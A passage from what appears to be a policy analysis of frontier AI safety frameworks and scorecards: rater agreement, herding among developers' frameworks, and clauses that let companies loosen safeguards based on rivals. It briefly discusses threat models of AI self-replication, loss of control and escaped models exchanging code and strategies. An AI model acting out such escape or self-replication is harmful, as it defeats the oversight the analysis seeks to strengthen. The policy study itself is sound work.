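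The rise from 0.58 to 0.9 doesn't show that the raters were coming to agree, because the higher figure comes from comparing SaferAI's scores with grades for partly different documents. The winter reviewers, whose evidence ran to 8 November 2025, very probably read the same versions of the frameworks as SaferAI, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all revised or replaced theirs by the summer. The institute says SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, and it would be fairer to compare those with the summer grades.

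Chance could also explain both figures. Of the 120 ways to rank five companies, five have a correlation of at least 0.9 with SaferAI's order, so a random ranking would do this well about 4% of the time. If the winter grades were shuffled at random among the companies, the correlation would be at least 0.58 one time in five. Changing a single grade can also shift the result considerably. If the winter reviewers had given Google DeepMind a C, one step lower, the correlation would have been 0.79 instead of 0.58.

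A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. SaferAI's order has a correlation of 0.7 with AI Lab Watch's July 2025 order, but one scorecard had Meta and Google DeepMind almost level and the other gave Google DeepMind four times Meta's score.

### How independent are the raters?

Agreement between scorecards would be stronger evidence if the raters had worked separately. The Future of Life Institute took its four framework indicators from SaferAI, which also supplied the evidence behind SaferAI's own ratings. The institute says it left all the scoring to its reviewers, but in July it published a sheet on risk identification (Future of Life Institute, 2025) that has a percentage score for each company on each criterion, arranged in SaferAI's structure. Those scores might have influenced any reviewer who saw them before grading.

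The index's existential safety domain also uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research. The three scorecards therefore share sources, and an error in one could spread to another. Their disagreements over Meta and Google DeepMind at least show that the raters don't simply copy each other's conclusions.

The raters have interests too. The institute campaigns for stricter AI policy, and some of its indicators reflect this. Three of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain cover a company's position on AI safety laws, whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. If reviewers gave all ten equal weight, those three would make up 5% of the overall score, or at most about 0.2 points. That wouldn't change the overall picture, but it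 could change a letter grade, since OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points.

The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Two of them, David Krueger and Sneha Revanur, have founded organisations, and Revanur's organisation campaigns for AI regulation. Krueger called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous" when the index came out. Strong views like these could make a reviewer grade harshly, but they are less likely to explain why one company ranks above another. The same applies to Stein-Perlman, who says he is worried that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

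SaferAI's work on G42's framework is a more specific conflict of interest, because it could favour one company. Even if the scorers were fair, G42 had help from people who knew what SaferAI considers good risk management. Its score may reflect how well an adviser can help a company write to a rubric more than how well G42 manages risk.

### Writing to the rubric

Berg and colleagues warn that chief executives paid according to an ESG rating might "hit the target" but "miss the point". AI developers can easily find out what scorecards reward. SaferAI publishes its suggested improvements, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) explains how companies can raise their future scores "with relatively modest effort". A company could quickly add many of SaferAI's provisions to its framework.

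The raters could answer that a rubric is meant to influence what companies promise. If G42 promises yearly external audits because a rater likes them, outsiders can still complain when the audits don't happen. The problem is when a company raises its score without changing anything else, which is easiest if the scorecard covers only written promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputations.

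This kind of gaming is harder when scorecards disagree, since a provision written to satisfy one rater may not improve a developer's score with another. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings partly because companies could manipulate a fixed and imperfect measure. But the 2022 study points out that disagreement also gives companies mixed signals about which improvements will count, so they may invest less in all of them. For AI developers, a sensible compromise would be for raters to agree on the facts, such as whether a framework promises an outside audit, but judge separately how valuable that promise is.

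The raters don't ask readers to put much faith in the totals. Stelling and colleagues say their results complement the other scorecards because each measures a different part of safety practice. Stein-Perlman announced his redesigned site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, where he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. One reader called the percentages guesswork, asked what a score of 100% or 37% would mean, and wanted him to drop them. He defended them as much better than nothing and much better than any existing substitute.

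That defence works for large differences, such as the one between Anthropic and DeepSeek, but not for a one-point lead. Percentages from different scorecards also can't be compared without knowing what each one measures. An earlier scorecard from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence found that the best company met 82% of 42 recommended practices. SaferAI's best score is 34%, but the two scorecards used different standards, so the lower figure doesn't mean companies have got worse. The centre also published a spreadsheet that let readers enter their own scores and see how the results changed, which is a better response to disagreement than a more precise total.

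### Do ratings change what companies do?

Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Successive editions of the index contain a few possible examples.

The clearest example is the institute's survey. In December 2025 the institute advised Meta to fill it in, and Meta had done so by the next edition. The index almost certainly influenced that decision, since the survey exists only for the index. But answering a questionnaire doesn't make a model safer, and xAI answered earlier surveys but not the latest one.

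Whistleblowing policies are a more substantial example. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI was the only company that had published one by July 2025. By December Anthropic had shared more details of its policy and promised to publish it, and by July 2026 it had done so. The index may have contributed, since it scores companies on whether they publish these policies, but so may a law protecting AI whistleblowers that California passed during the same period. In December the institute told Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to publish policies, but none had by July 2026.

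Ratings seem to have had less influence on more expensive or restrictive practices. The institute asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for measurable thresholds in December 2025 and had to ask all three again in July 2026. In July 2025 it praised Anthropic for running the only trials with human participants to assess biological risk. In December it noted that Anthropic's latest assessment had no such trial. In July 2026 it found that none of the nine companies had run one for the flagship models it reviewed, though Anthropic came first overall in all three editions.

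## Does agreement among frameworks show wisdom or herding?

Eleven of the twelve 2025 frameworks cover biological weapons, ten cover cyberattacks in general, and nine use capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum sees a consensus emerging on which risks belong in a framework. If each company studied the evidence on its own and reached the same conclusion, their agreement is a good reason to believe it. If they followed one another, which economists call herding, the twelve frameworks may provide little more evidence than one.

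### When agreement is strong evidence

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority can be much more reliable than its individual members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, his theorem assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and that whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is.

Suppose several developers each have a 70% chance of correctly answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether the next generation of models could help novices make biological weapons. If their answers are independent, the majority view among three developers will be right 78% of the time, and among eleven developers 92% of the time.

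A lopsided vote is even stronger evidence. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the outset, each independent "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and each "no" divides them by the same amount. A vote of eleven to one leaves a surplus of ten, so the odds are

(0.7 / 0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,800 to 1

The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether a model can help a novice make a weapon is such a question, but how much risk the public should bear is partly a question of values. Most capability thresholds combine the two, so even if developers chose the same threshold completely independently, their agreement wouldn't show that it is in the right place.

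It is also hard to interpret a framework's omission of a risk. Six of the twelve frameworks cover automated AI research and six don't. A company may leave the domain out because its own models are too weak for the risk to matter, even if it thinks the risk is real. The six omissions therefore don't necessarily count as votes against the risk that cancel out the six inclusions.

### What shared sources do to the count

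Developers' judgements are unlikely to be independent. If n judgements have errors of equal variance σ² and the average correlation between them is r, then

variance of their average = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With independent judgements, the variance would be σ²/n. The correlated judgements are therefore worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

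For twelve frameworks at r = 0.5, this is 12/6.5, or about 1.8. The value 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured r for safety frameworks. The table shows how much the result depends on r.

| Average correlation (r) | Twelve frameworks are worth | Most that any number could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

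The last column is 1/r. At r = 0.5, a hundred more frameworks would be worth less than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that such limits apply to dependent sources in general. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies the same formula to committees, where averaging removes the members' individual biases but leaves the ones they share.

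The formula describes averages, so it is only a rough guide to votes. But if eleven companies' agreement were worth two independent "yes" votes, the odds would fall from 4,800:1 to about 5:1.

Judges can make correlated errors without copying each other. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most often chosen by 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent voters with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

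The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes if they share evidence, concepts or methods. AI developers share all of these. They read the same studies of biological risk and often imagine the same attacker, a novice with some scientific training. If a popular biology test overstates how dangerous models are, every company that relies on it will probably make the same error.

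Unanimous mistakes also become far more likely when advisers' answers are correlated. In a simulation reported in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), each of fourteen advisers was right 70% of the time. If their answers were independent, all fourteen would be wrong about 5 times in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.5 between the hidden variables that determined their answers, all fourteen were wrong about 1.5% of the time.

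### How companies can agree without judging for themselves

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. Restaurant A starts as the very slight favourite. Ninety-nine people have private information that B is better, but the one person whose information favours A chooses first and picks A. The second person's information favours B, but it only cancels out what the first person seems to know, so she goes with the slight favourite, A. The third person learns nothing new from her choice, and eventually all 100 people are in the worse restaurant, even though each of them chose sensibly.

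Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out how often this goes wrong. In their basic model, each person has private evidence that is right with probability p and can see what earlier people decided but not why. Once the first two have made the same choice, the third should copy them whatever her own evidence suggests, and so should everybody after her. This is an informational cascade. The chance that a long series of people settles on the wrong choice is

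(2 − p)(1 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

At p = 0.7, the cascade is wrong about 25% of the time, compared with 30% for one person deciding alone and 8% for a majority of eleven independent people. The cascade therefore makes almost no use of what the later people know.

Safety frameworks don't fit this model exactly, because companies publish at least some of their reasoning. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that people can correct a mistaken trend if they can see each other's evidence as well as their choices. But the fewer reasons a framework gives for its decisions, the better the model fits.

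Cascades aren't the only explanation for companies becoming alike. DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The iron cage revisited*, described three pressures that make organisations in the same field more similar:

- Legal pressure (they call it coercive) comes from governments and others with power over an organisation. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe their capability thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice requires risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.
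- Imitative pressure comes from uncertainty. A company that doesn't know what a good framework looks like can copy one from a company with a good reputation.
- Professional pressure comes from people with similar training who share ideas, advise several organisations or move between them.

All twelve companies had published frameworks by March 2025, before either set of rules was final, so legal pressure can't explain how the agreement began. But that pressure makes future agreement weaker evidence, because once the law requires thresholds, a new framework that contains them shows only that the company is complying.

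### Where the common features came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, published a template for these policies, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, on 26 September 2023, about a week after Anthropic's first policy. METR said it had been consulting with several parties on the idea. It recommended five components and offered sample language for each. All nine elements that METR later looked for in its surveys fit under those five components.

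| Component of the 2023 template | Matching elements in METR's surveys |
|---|---|
| Limits | Capability thresholds |
| Protections | Security of model weights; safeguards on deployed models |
| Evaluation | Drawing out full abilities; timing and frequency of tests |
| Response | Conditions for halting deployment; for halting development |
| Accountability | Accountability; process for updating the policy |

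The frameworks match METR's list partly because of how METR made it. METR had promoted the template and drew its list from the first three frameworks, so those three were bound to score perfectly. The other nine contain 62 of a possible 81 elements, or 77%, compared with 82% for all twelve. That is still a lot of agreement, but METR would have missed any feature that only the later frameworks shared.

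The later companies also had instructions to follow, because they had signed commitments in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay below them, and not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't. METR (2024) described the first three frameworks as expanding on those commitments, which made these frameworks obvious templates for a company writing its first. Yet the public promise didn't make every company conform. METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

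Agreement grew slightly during 2025. In March, METR found 84 of the 108 possible elements in the twelve frameworks, and in December it found 89. Some of the change comes from xAI, which replaced its draft with a framework that added conditions for halting deployment and provisions on accountability. METR may also have read some of the other frameworks more generously the second time.

Some of the wording can be traced too. METR's template used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles, and noted that others called this self-replication. Magic's policy lists the risk under METR's name and abbreviation. Microsoft rates capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, the same four levels OpenAI used in its 2023 framework. Both companies' Critical levels also mention helping an expert develop a "highly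 dangerous novel threat". That phrase is stronger evidence of borrowing than the four levels, because security specialists have long used the same scale to rate software flaws.

The people who worked on the frameworks also overlap. METR credited much of the template's content and design to Paul Christiano, who had earlier led alignment research at OpenAI. It also thanked Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, for help with framing and language. SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The Frontier Model Forum describes workshops, partnerships with outside experts, and forums where developers can disclose risks to each other. Such exchanges are a good way to spread knowledge, but they spread mistakes too.

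There is also evidence that developers used their own judgement. OpenAI's 2023 framework covered persuasion, but its 2025 version doesn't, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in 2025, so neither could have simply been following the other. Developers also chose different baselines for biological uplift and different ways to measure the acceleration of AI research, which suggests that they borrowed the general structure more than the details.

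Several developers have also done their own threat analysis. The Forum says they do research in-house and commission studies, using methods such as forecasting, expert surveys and tabletop exercises. In biology, METR lists assessments by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and RAND. Anthropic, for example, tested how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices and whether it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen. When such studies use different methods and reach similar conclusions, their agreement is stronger evidence than matching lists of risks.

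### Signs that separate wisdom from herding

Outsiders can't measure r, but they can look for signs of whether it is high or low.

The easiest way to look for herding is to check whether developers give reasons for a shared threshold and whether those reasons differ. Two companies that reach the same threshold from different evidence provide more support for it than two that cite the same study. A company that gives no reason adds almost no support, since an outsider can't rule out that it copied the threshold.

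Timing also helps show why a company changed its framework. A change made soon after the company's own tests reveal something new probably reflects those tests, while one made soon after a rival's announcement may be following the rival. Timing alone can mislead, though, because both companies may be reacting to the same event.

Agreement from outside the usual network is better evidence of wisdom. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute that didn't sign the Seoul commitments, published a framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework set "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings, covering cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

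The laboratory works under a different government and has different commercial interests, so it had less reason to conform to American companies. But the American companies' frameworks had been public for more than a year, and Concordia AI takes part in international discussions of AI safety. The laboratory's agreement on biology and cybersecurity therefore shows that the case for including them persuaded people outside the original group, but not that those people came up with the idea independently. The inclusion of manipulation is harder to attribute to copying, since only two of the twelve frameworks had it.

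Finally, outsiders can watch how companies respond when a finding contradicts the common view. Bikhchandani and colleagues predict that cascades are fragile, because a little new public information can outweigh the few early decisions that everyone relied on. A view based on many separate analyses should be more stable. But holding a view regardless of the evidence isn't wisdom either. Companies should be able to explain why the finding doesn't change their minds, or else change their frameworks.

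### Biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research

The focus on biological weapons began with a shared source and later gained separate support. METR used bioweapons as its first example in 2023, citing arguments by biologists that language models might remove barriers to making them. There was little experimental evidence at the time. In January 2024, RAND reported an exercise in which access to a language model made no statistically significant difference to the viability of teams' plans for a biological attack.

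Developers kept the biological domain, which was reasonable because RAND had tested existing models and the frameworks also covered future ones. OpenAI later found that o1-preview could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, and that its deep research model, before safeguards, was close to giving novices meaningful help. Developers had therefore held to the common view despite a contrary result, and later evidence supported it. This wasn't a very demanding test of the view, however, because no study of an existing model can refute a prediction about a future one.

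The template had less influence on how frameworks treat cyberattacks. METR mentioned them mainly as something a self-replicating model might do, while OpenAI made cybersecurity a category of its own in 2023. METR's list of the risks Anthropic covers didn't include cyber operations in March 2025 but did in December. By 2026 there was much more direct evidence of the risk, including Astra's attacks on hardened software and the break-in at Hugging Face, so an outsider hardly needs to know how many frameworks mention cyberattacks to judge it.

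The agreement on automated AI research covers only half the frameworks, and developers and their advisers give much the same reasons for it. METR warned in 2023 that automating research could quickly lead to abilities nobody knows how to handle, and the Frontier Model Forum says rapid self-improvement could leave less time to deal with other risks. Meta's 2026 framework describes capabilities emerging faster than the company can evaluate them. These are all versions of one argument, that progress could outrun safety work. It is a good argument, but three organisations making it provide less support than three separate arguments would.

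Developers could contribute separate evidence about AI speeding up research more easily than about biology, because each can measure the effect on its own work. If several companies published their measurements and methods, outsiders could compare the results instead of counting how many frameworks agree.

### Capability thresholds

Capability thresholds are the clearest case of agreement with a common origin. They were the first component of METR's template and part of the Seoul commitments. One reason METR gave for them was that it hoped they would appeal both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry, because developers would stop only if tests revealed dangerous abilities. That helps explain why so many companies could accept thresholds, but it doesn't show that thresholds work.

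METR acknowledged that the approach depended on tests that might miss dangers or constantly raise false alarms. So the agreement of nine companies adds little to the original argument for thresholds, and experience with using thresholds is better evidence. OpenAI's decision on Astra suggests that thresholds can still work when the tests behind them stop being useful, provided the company looks for better ones.

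The 2026 revisions gave Anthropic and Meta more freedom in how they handle a dangerous model. This could mean a cascade is starting to reverse, but Google DeepMind raised its security standard nine days after Meta's change. All three companies kept their capability thresholds. They disagree more about what a company should do after a model crosses a threshold, including how much that should depend on rivals.

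### Why borrowing can still be sensible

Companies could reply that there is nothing wrong with copying a good idea. A small developer with no biologists would be foolish to ignore what Anthropic and OpenAI have learned, just as a new airline would be foolish to write its safety checklists from scratch. Bikhchandani and colleagues call it entirely rational to take other people's decisions into account, even for someone who places no value on conformity. METR planned for frameworks to spread this way. It hoped that several developers would adopt them within months, and that outsiders would then compare and criticise them, leading to better ones.

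Some agreement is also valuable no matter who started it. Drivers benefit from all using the same side of the road, though neither side is the correct one. Similarly, if developers defined "novice" the same way, outsiders could compare their test results more easily.

A small developer may therefore be right to copy a threshold from OpenAI, but an outsider would be wrong to treat the copy as further evidence for that threshold. Copying also works better for some provisions than for others. A procedure for reporting incidents will probably suit many companies, but a threshold designed for a model behind a company's own safeguards may be much too loose for a model that anybody can download.

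Borrowing also harms others. A person who ignores her own information deprives everyone after her of it, which Banerjee calls the herd externality. An AI company's own threat analysis helps every other developer, but the company pays the whole expense, so companies will tend to do too little of it.

In Banerjee's model, everyone can be better off if the first few people must choose without seeing each other's choices. It is too late for that with biological weapons, but developers could try it with the next risk they consider adding to their frameworks. Two or three of them, or independent research groups, could analyse the risk separately and record their conclusions before sharing them. Some of the work would overlap, and they might have to keep dangerous details private. If they then agreed, outsiders would have a much better reason to trust the result.

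## What happens when developers set safeguards by looking at competitors?

A developer may end up safer if it copies a careful rival, but less safe if it measures itself against a careless one. Several companies' frameworks include a competitor-relative clause, which lets a developer judge its risk, or lower its safeguards, based on what rivals have released. The usual reasoning is that one company's precautions achieve little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere.

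*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), examined thirteen frameworks, the twelve in METR's survey and one from Shanghai AI Laboratory. At least six referred to rivals' models, explicitly or implicitly. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they might lower their safeguards, and Google DeepMind wrote that it might adjust its security levels. Microsoft and Amazon wrote only that they measure uplift against tools already available, which could include rivals' models. Meta's "uniquely enable" standard had a similar effect. Even these weaker references matter because, if a rival's release raises the baseline, a new model may never reach the threshold that would require its developer to add the safeguard.

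### The wording at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic broadened this clause considerably in October 2024. OpenAI had no such clause in its 2023 framework but added one in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the addition. The table compares the two clauses as they stood in mid-2025.

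| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival has done | Passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards |
| Evidence required | Not stated | OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" it |
| Effect on total risk | Anthropic's addition would be "small" | The change must not "meaningfully increase" it |
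| Lowest permitted level | Not stated | More protective than the rival |
| Disclosure | The overall level of risk from AI, including Anthropic's own | That OpenAI is adjusting its safeguards, with information to support its claim |
| Other duties | Press the US government to regulate | None |

Anthropic could have lowered its safeguards when a rival was only on track to pass a threshold. OpenAI has to wait until a rival's model exists, and it must meet more conditions before lowering its own safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Anthropic also promised to keep "more conservative safeguards" than the rival, but the clause that Williams and colleagues quote contains no such promise.

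OpenAI says it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid a race to the bottom, but it doesn't say by how much. If a rival's safeguards stopped 10% of attempts at misuse, OpenAI could satisfy that condition by stopping 11%. The restriction on total risk is therefore stronger, but it is also the hardest to check.

OpenAI's clause is still in force, and the company used the framework that contains it to classify Astra in September 2026. In August, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a rewrite, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the clause. Anthropic has dropped its old clause, and version 3.4 of its policy, which it still listed as current on 2 December 2026, has different rules for taking rivals into account.

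### Three judgements before lowering a safeguard

To use a clause like OpenAI's, a company has to judge whether a rival's model is as dangerous as its own, whether the rival's safeguards are weaker, and whether lowering its own safeguards would leave total risk about the same. Williams and colleagues note that none of the companies explains in its framework how it would make these judgements. If a company had an 80% chance of getting each one right, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time.

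#### The rival's capability

Developers struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections before it had settled whether the model needed them. Anthropic has since explained that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, but that these results don't establish whether the risk is low or high. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

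A company knows much less about a rival's model than about its own. It may have only model cards, research papers and press releases, which can be incomplete, rely on different tests or exaggerate what the model can do. Anthropic added protection because it was unsure about its own model, and uncertainty about a rival's model is equally a reason to keep protection in place. A company that takes a rival's boasts at face value will remove that protection instead.

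#### The rival's safeguards

Companies keep some safeguards secret for commercial or security reasons, and testers may not be able to detect every safeguard from a model's behaviour. Two companies can also get equally good protection from different techniques, so a company that lacks a particular technique isn't necessarily less well protected. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards.

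Outside testers have since made part of this easier. FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to jailbreak four leading models give companies a common measure of resistance to misuse. They don't cover how well a company protects its weights from theft.

A developer with several rivals can also unintentionally mislead itself. It will tend to compare itself with the rival that looks least safe, which is also the one whose safeguards it is most likely to have underestimated.

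#### The effect on total risk

Suppose terrorists want help with a biological weapon, and a rival's unprotected model can already provide it. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold if a second company is to drop its safeguards without adding to the risk:

- the terrorists know that the rival's model can help them;
- they can switch to it easily;
- using both models together gives them no more help than using one.

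They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. Terrorists may use the best-known model and never discover that an obscure one would help them more. They may also find it hard to move from a chatbot to an open-weight model that they have to run themselves.

Suppose attackers succeed 20% of the time with one developer's unprotected model and 1% of the time with another's protected model. If 30% of attackers would use only the protected model and the rest use the unprotected one, the average success rate is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 1 = 14.3%. Removing the safeguards raises it to 20%, producing about 40% more successful attacks. Even if every attacker could use either model, removing the safeguards would still add risk if using two unprotected models together raised the success rate from 20% to, say, 25%.

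The argument is even weaker for accidents, because the number of people harmed grows with the number of users. If one company's chatbot gives dangerous health advice, another company that removes its protections against such advice exposes its own users to the same danger.

It is weakest for loss of control. Williams and colleagues give the example of two risky models that each carry a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one event is

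1 − 0.99² = 1.99%

or almost double the risk from one model. Now suppose the second developer's safeguards had been keeping its own chance down to 0.1%. The total would have been about 1.1%, so by dropping to its rival's level the developer would raise the total by about 80%. It could truthfully say that its model was no more dangerous than one that already existed, but not that it had left total risk unchanged. The total would be lower than 1.99% if the same circumstances tended to make both models fail. It could be higher if escaped models made each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code and strategies.

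### How standards could fall

Standards could erode even if every company made these judgements perfectly. Williams and colleagues describe a sudden fall, which begins when one company abandons the usual standard, and a slow drift, in which each company lowers its standards by too little to cause alarm.

In a hypothetical example of the sudden fall, six developers each impose one unit of risk, for a total of six. One of them then abandons its safeguards and imposes ten units. If the other five keep their safeguards, the total is 15. If they all match the defector, it is 60. Requiring them to stay safer than the defector may not help much. If each stays 10% safer, it imposes nine units and the total is 55. Of the 49 units added, nine come from the defector and 40 from the five developers that followed it.

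This calculation adds up the risks as if they were separate. That is reasonable for small chances of losing control, but less so for misuse, since attackers can switch between models. The calculation also assumes that each company reacts to a single defector. If each waited until three rivals had lowered their safeguards, one defector would not lead the others to lower theirs.

For the slow drift, suppose the first of six developers accepts 5% more risk than the usual standard, and each of the others in turn accepts 5% more than the last. The sixth developer's risk is then

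1.05⁶ ≈ 1.34

times the original, or 34% more. The six developers' combined risk is 19% higher, because the earlier ones have moved less. After a second round, the last developer would be accepting 80% more risk than the original standard. Each decision would have looked minor, and without a regulator or some other body adding up the total, the increase could go unnoticed. A limit fixed at 20% above the original standard would stop the fourth developer.

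A rule like OpenAI's would prevent this drift if companies could measure each other's risk accurately, since no company could accept more risk than the rival it cited. But if each company aims to accept 5% less risk than the last and overestimates that company's risk by 10%, it will accept 0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045 times the last one's true risk. After six companies, the risk will have risen by 30%, even though each believed it was being more careful than the last.

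### What the revisions show

Developers have loosened and tightened their frameworks, and only some of their reasons concern competitors. The table lists changes for which a company gave a reason.

| Revision | Change | Main reason given | Cites rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | One trigger for full testing moved from three months of improvements to six | Frequent deadlines left too little time for better tests | No |
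| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption of its own protocols may depend on others | Some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry uses them | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Added its competitor-relative clause | A careless rival limits how far OpenAI's safeguards can reduce risk | Yes |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders | Models at that level don't warrant it | No |
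| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped its promise to pause | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Yes |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Stricter monitoring and isolation of models in training | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's cyber abilities | No |

Google DeepMind's first framework didn't mention rivals' models. In version 2, the company wrote that it might follow its own protocols only if other developers had similar ones. It removed that line from version 3 in September 2025, which made its commitments firmer. But it still described its security recommendations as effective only if the whole field applied them.

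Google DeepMind also kept a narrower clause on security but changed the comparison in it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's quotation of version 2, Google DeepMind could adjust its security levels if a model was no more capable than widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Version 3 instead makes the comparison with publicly available models "that have weaker security applied". Those models no longer need a record free of known disasters, and a rival's weak security can itself be a reason for a lower level.

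xAI's change between February and August 2025, when it replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with the word "may", looks like the kind of loosening that competition might cause. But Williams and colleagues don't list xAI among the six companies that refer to rivals' models, even though their brief came out after the change. A company can weaken a commitment because of its lawyers, its costs or a change of mind, so the wording alone isn't evidence of a race.

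A single revision can also contain both kinds of change. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, along with a promise to make an "affirmative case" for safety at that point. It also removed radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations. GovAI found no explanation for removing these risks, but suggests that Anthropic may have come to see them as unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's argument about rivals doesn't explain why the risks are also absent from the list of what the whole industry ought to do.

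### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this as a binding promise to pause, but a clause about rivals in a footnote made all the commitments conditional.

Version 3 therefore changed less than it first appeared to, but it did reverse the default. GovAI explains that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and commits to stronger ones only if rivals adopt them or it has a clear lead. It hasn't lowered the safeguards it already uses.

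Anthropic's main argument is that one company can't make the risk to society acceptable alone, because that risk depends on every frontier developer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic says this situation hasn't yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

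Anthropic also gives reasons that would apply even if its rivals were careful. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce clear evidence of danger, which it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act. But the evidence was ambiguous, and the American government was more interested in competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest protections may also be more than any single company can achieve. RAND describes its highest security level, SL5, as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

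According to GovAI, Anthropic also believed that the old policy discouraged honesty. A company that has to pause or pay for very costly protections when its model crosses a threshold has a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it.

Anthropic replaced its old promise with three commitments that depend on its rivals. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

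- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all rivals with such models, now or soon, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and will delay if necessary.
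- If a rival has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a "significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These commitments leave out the important case where at least one rival has a comparable model and can't show that it is safe. The word "all" in the second commitment makes that case quite likely. If each of five rivals independently had an 80% chance of being able to make a strong argument, there would be only a 33% chance that all five could.

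Under Anthropic's rules, if the company considers the industry's overall risk high and relies partly on comparisons with rivals to justify going ahead, it must publish what it knows about their models and safeguards, how this affected its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the risk report. OpenAI's clause has no comparable approval requirement, but it does require OpenAI to stay safer than the rival it cites, which Anthropic's rules don't.

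### Objections to Anthropic's argument

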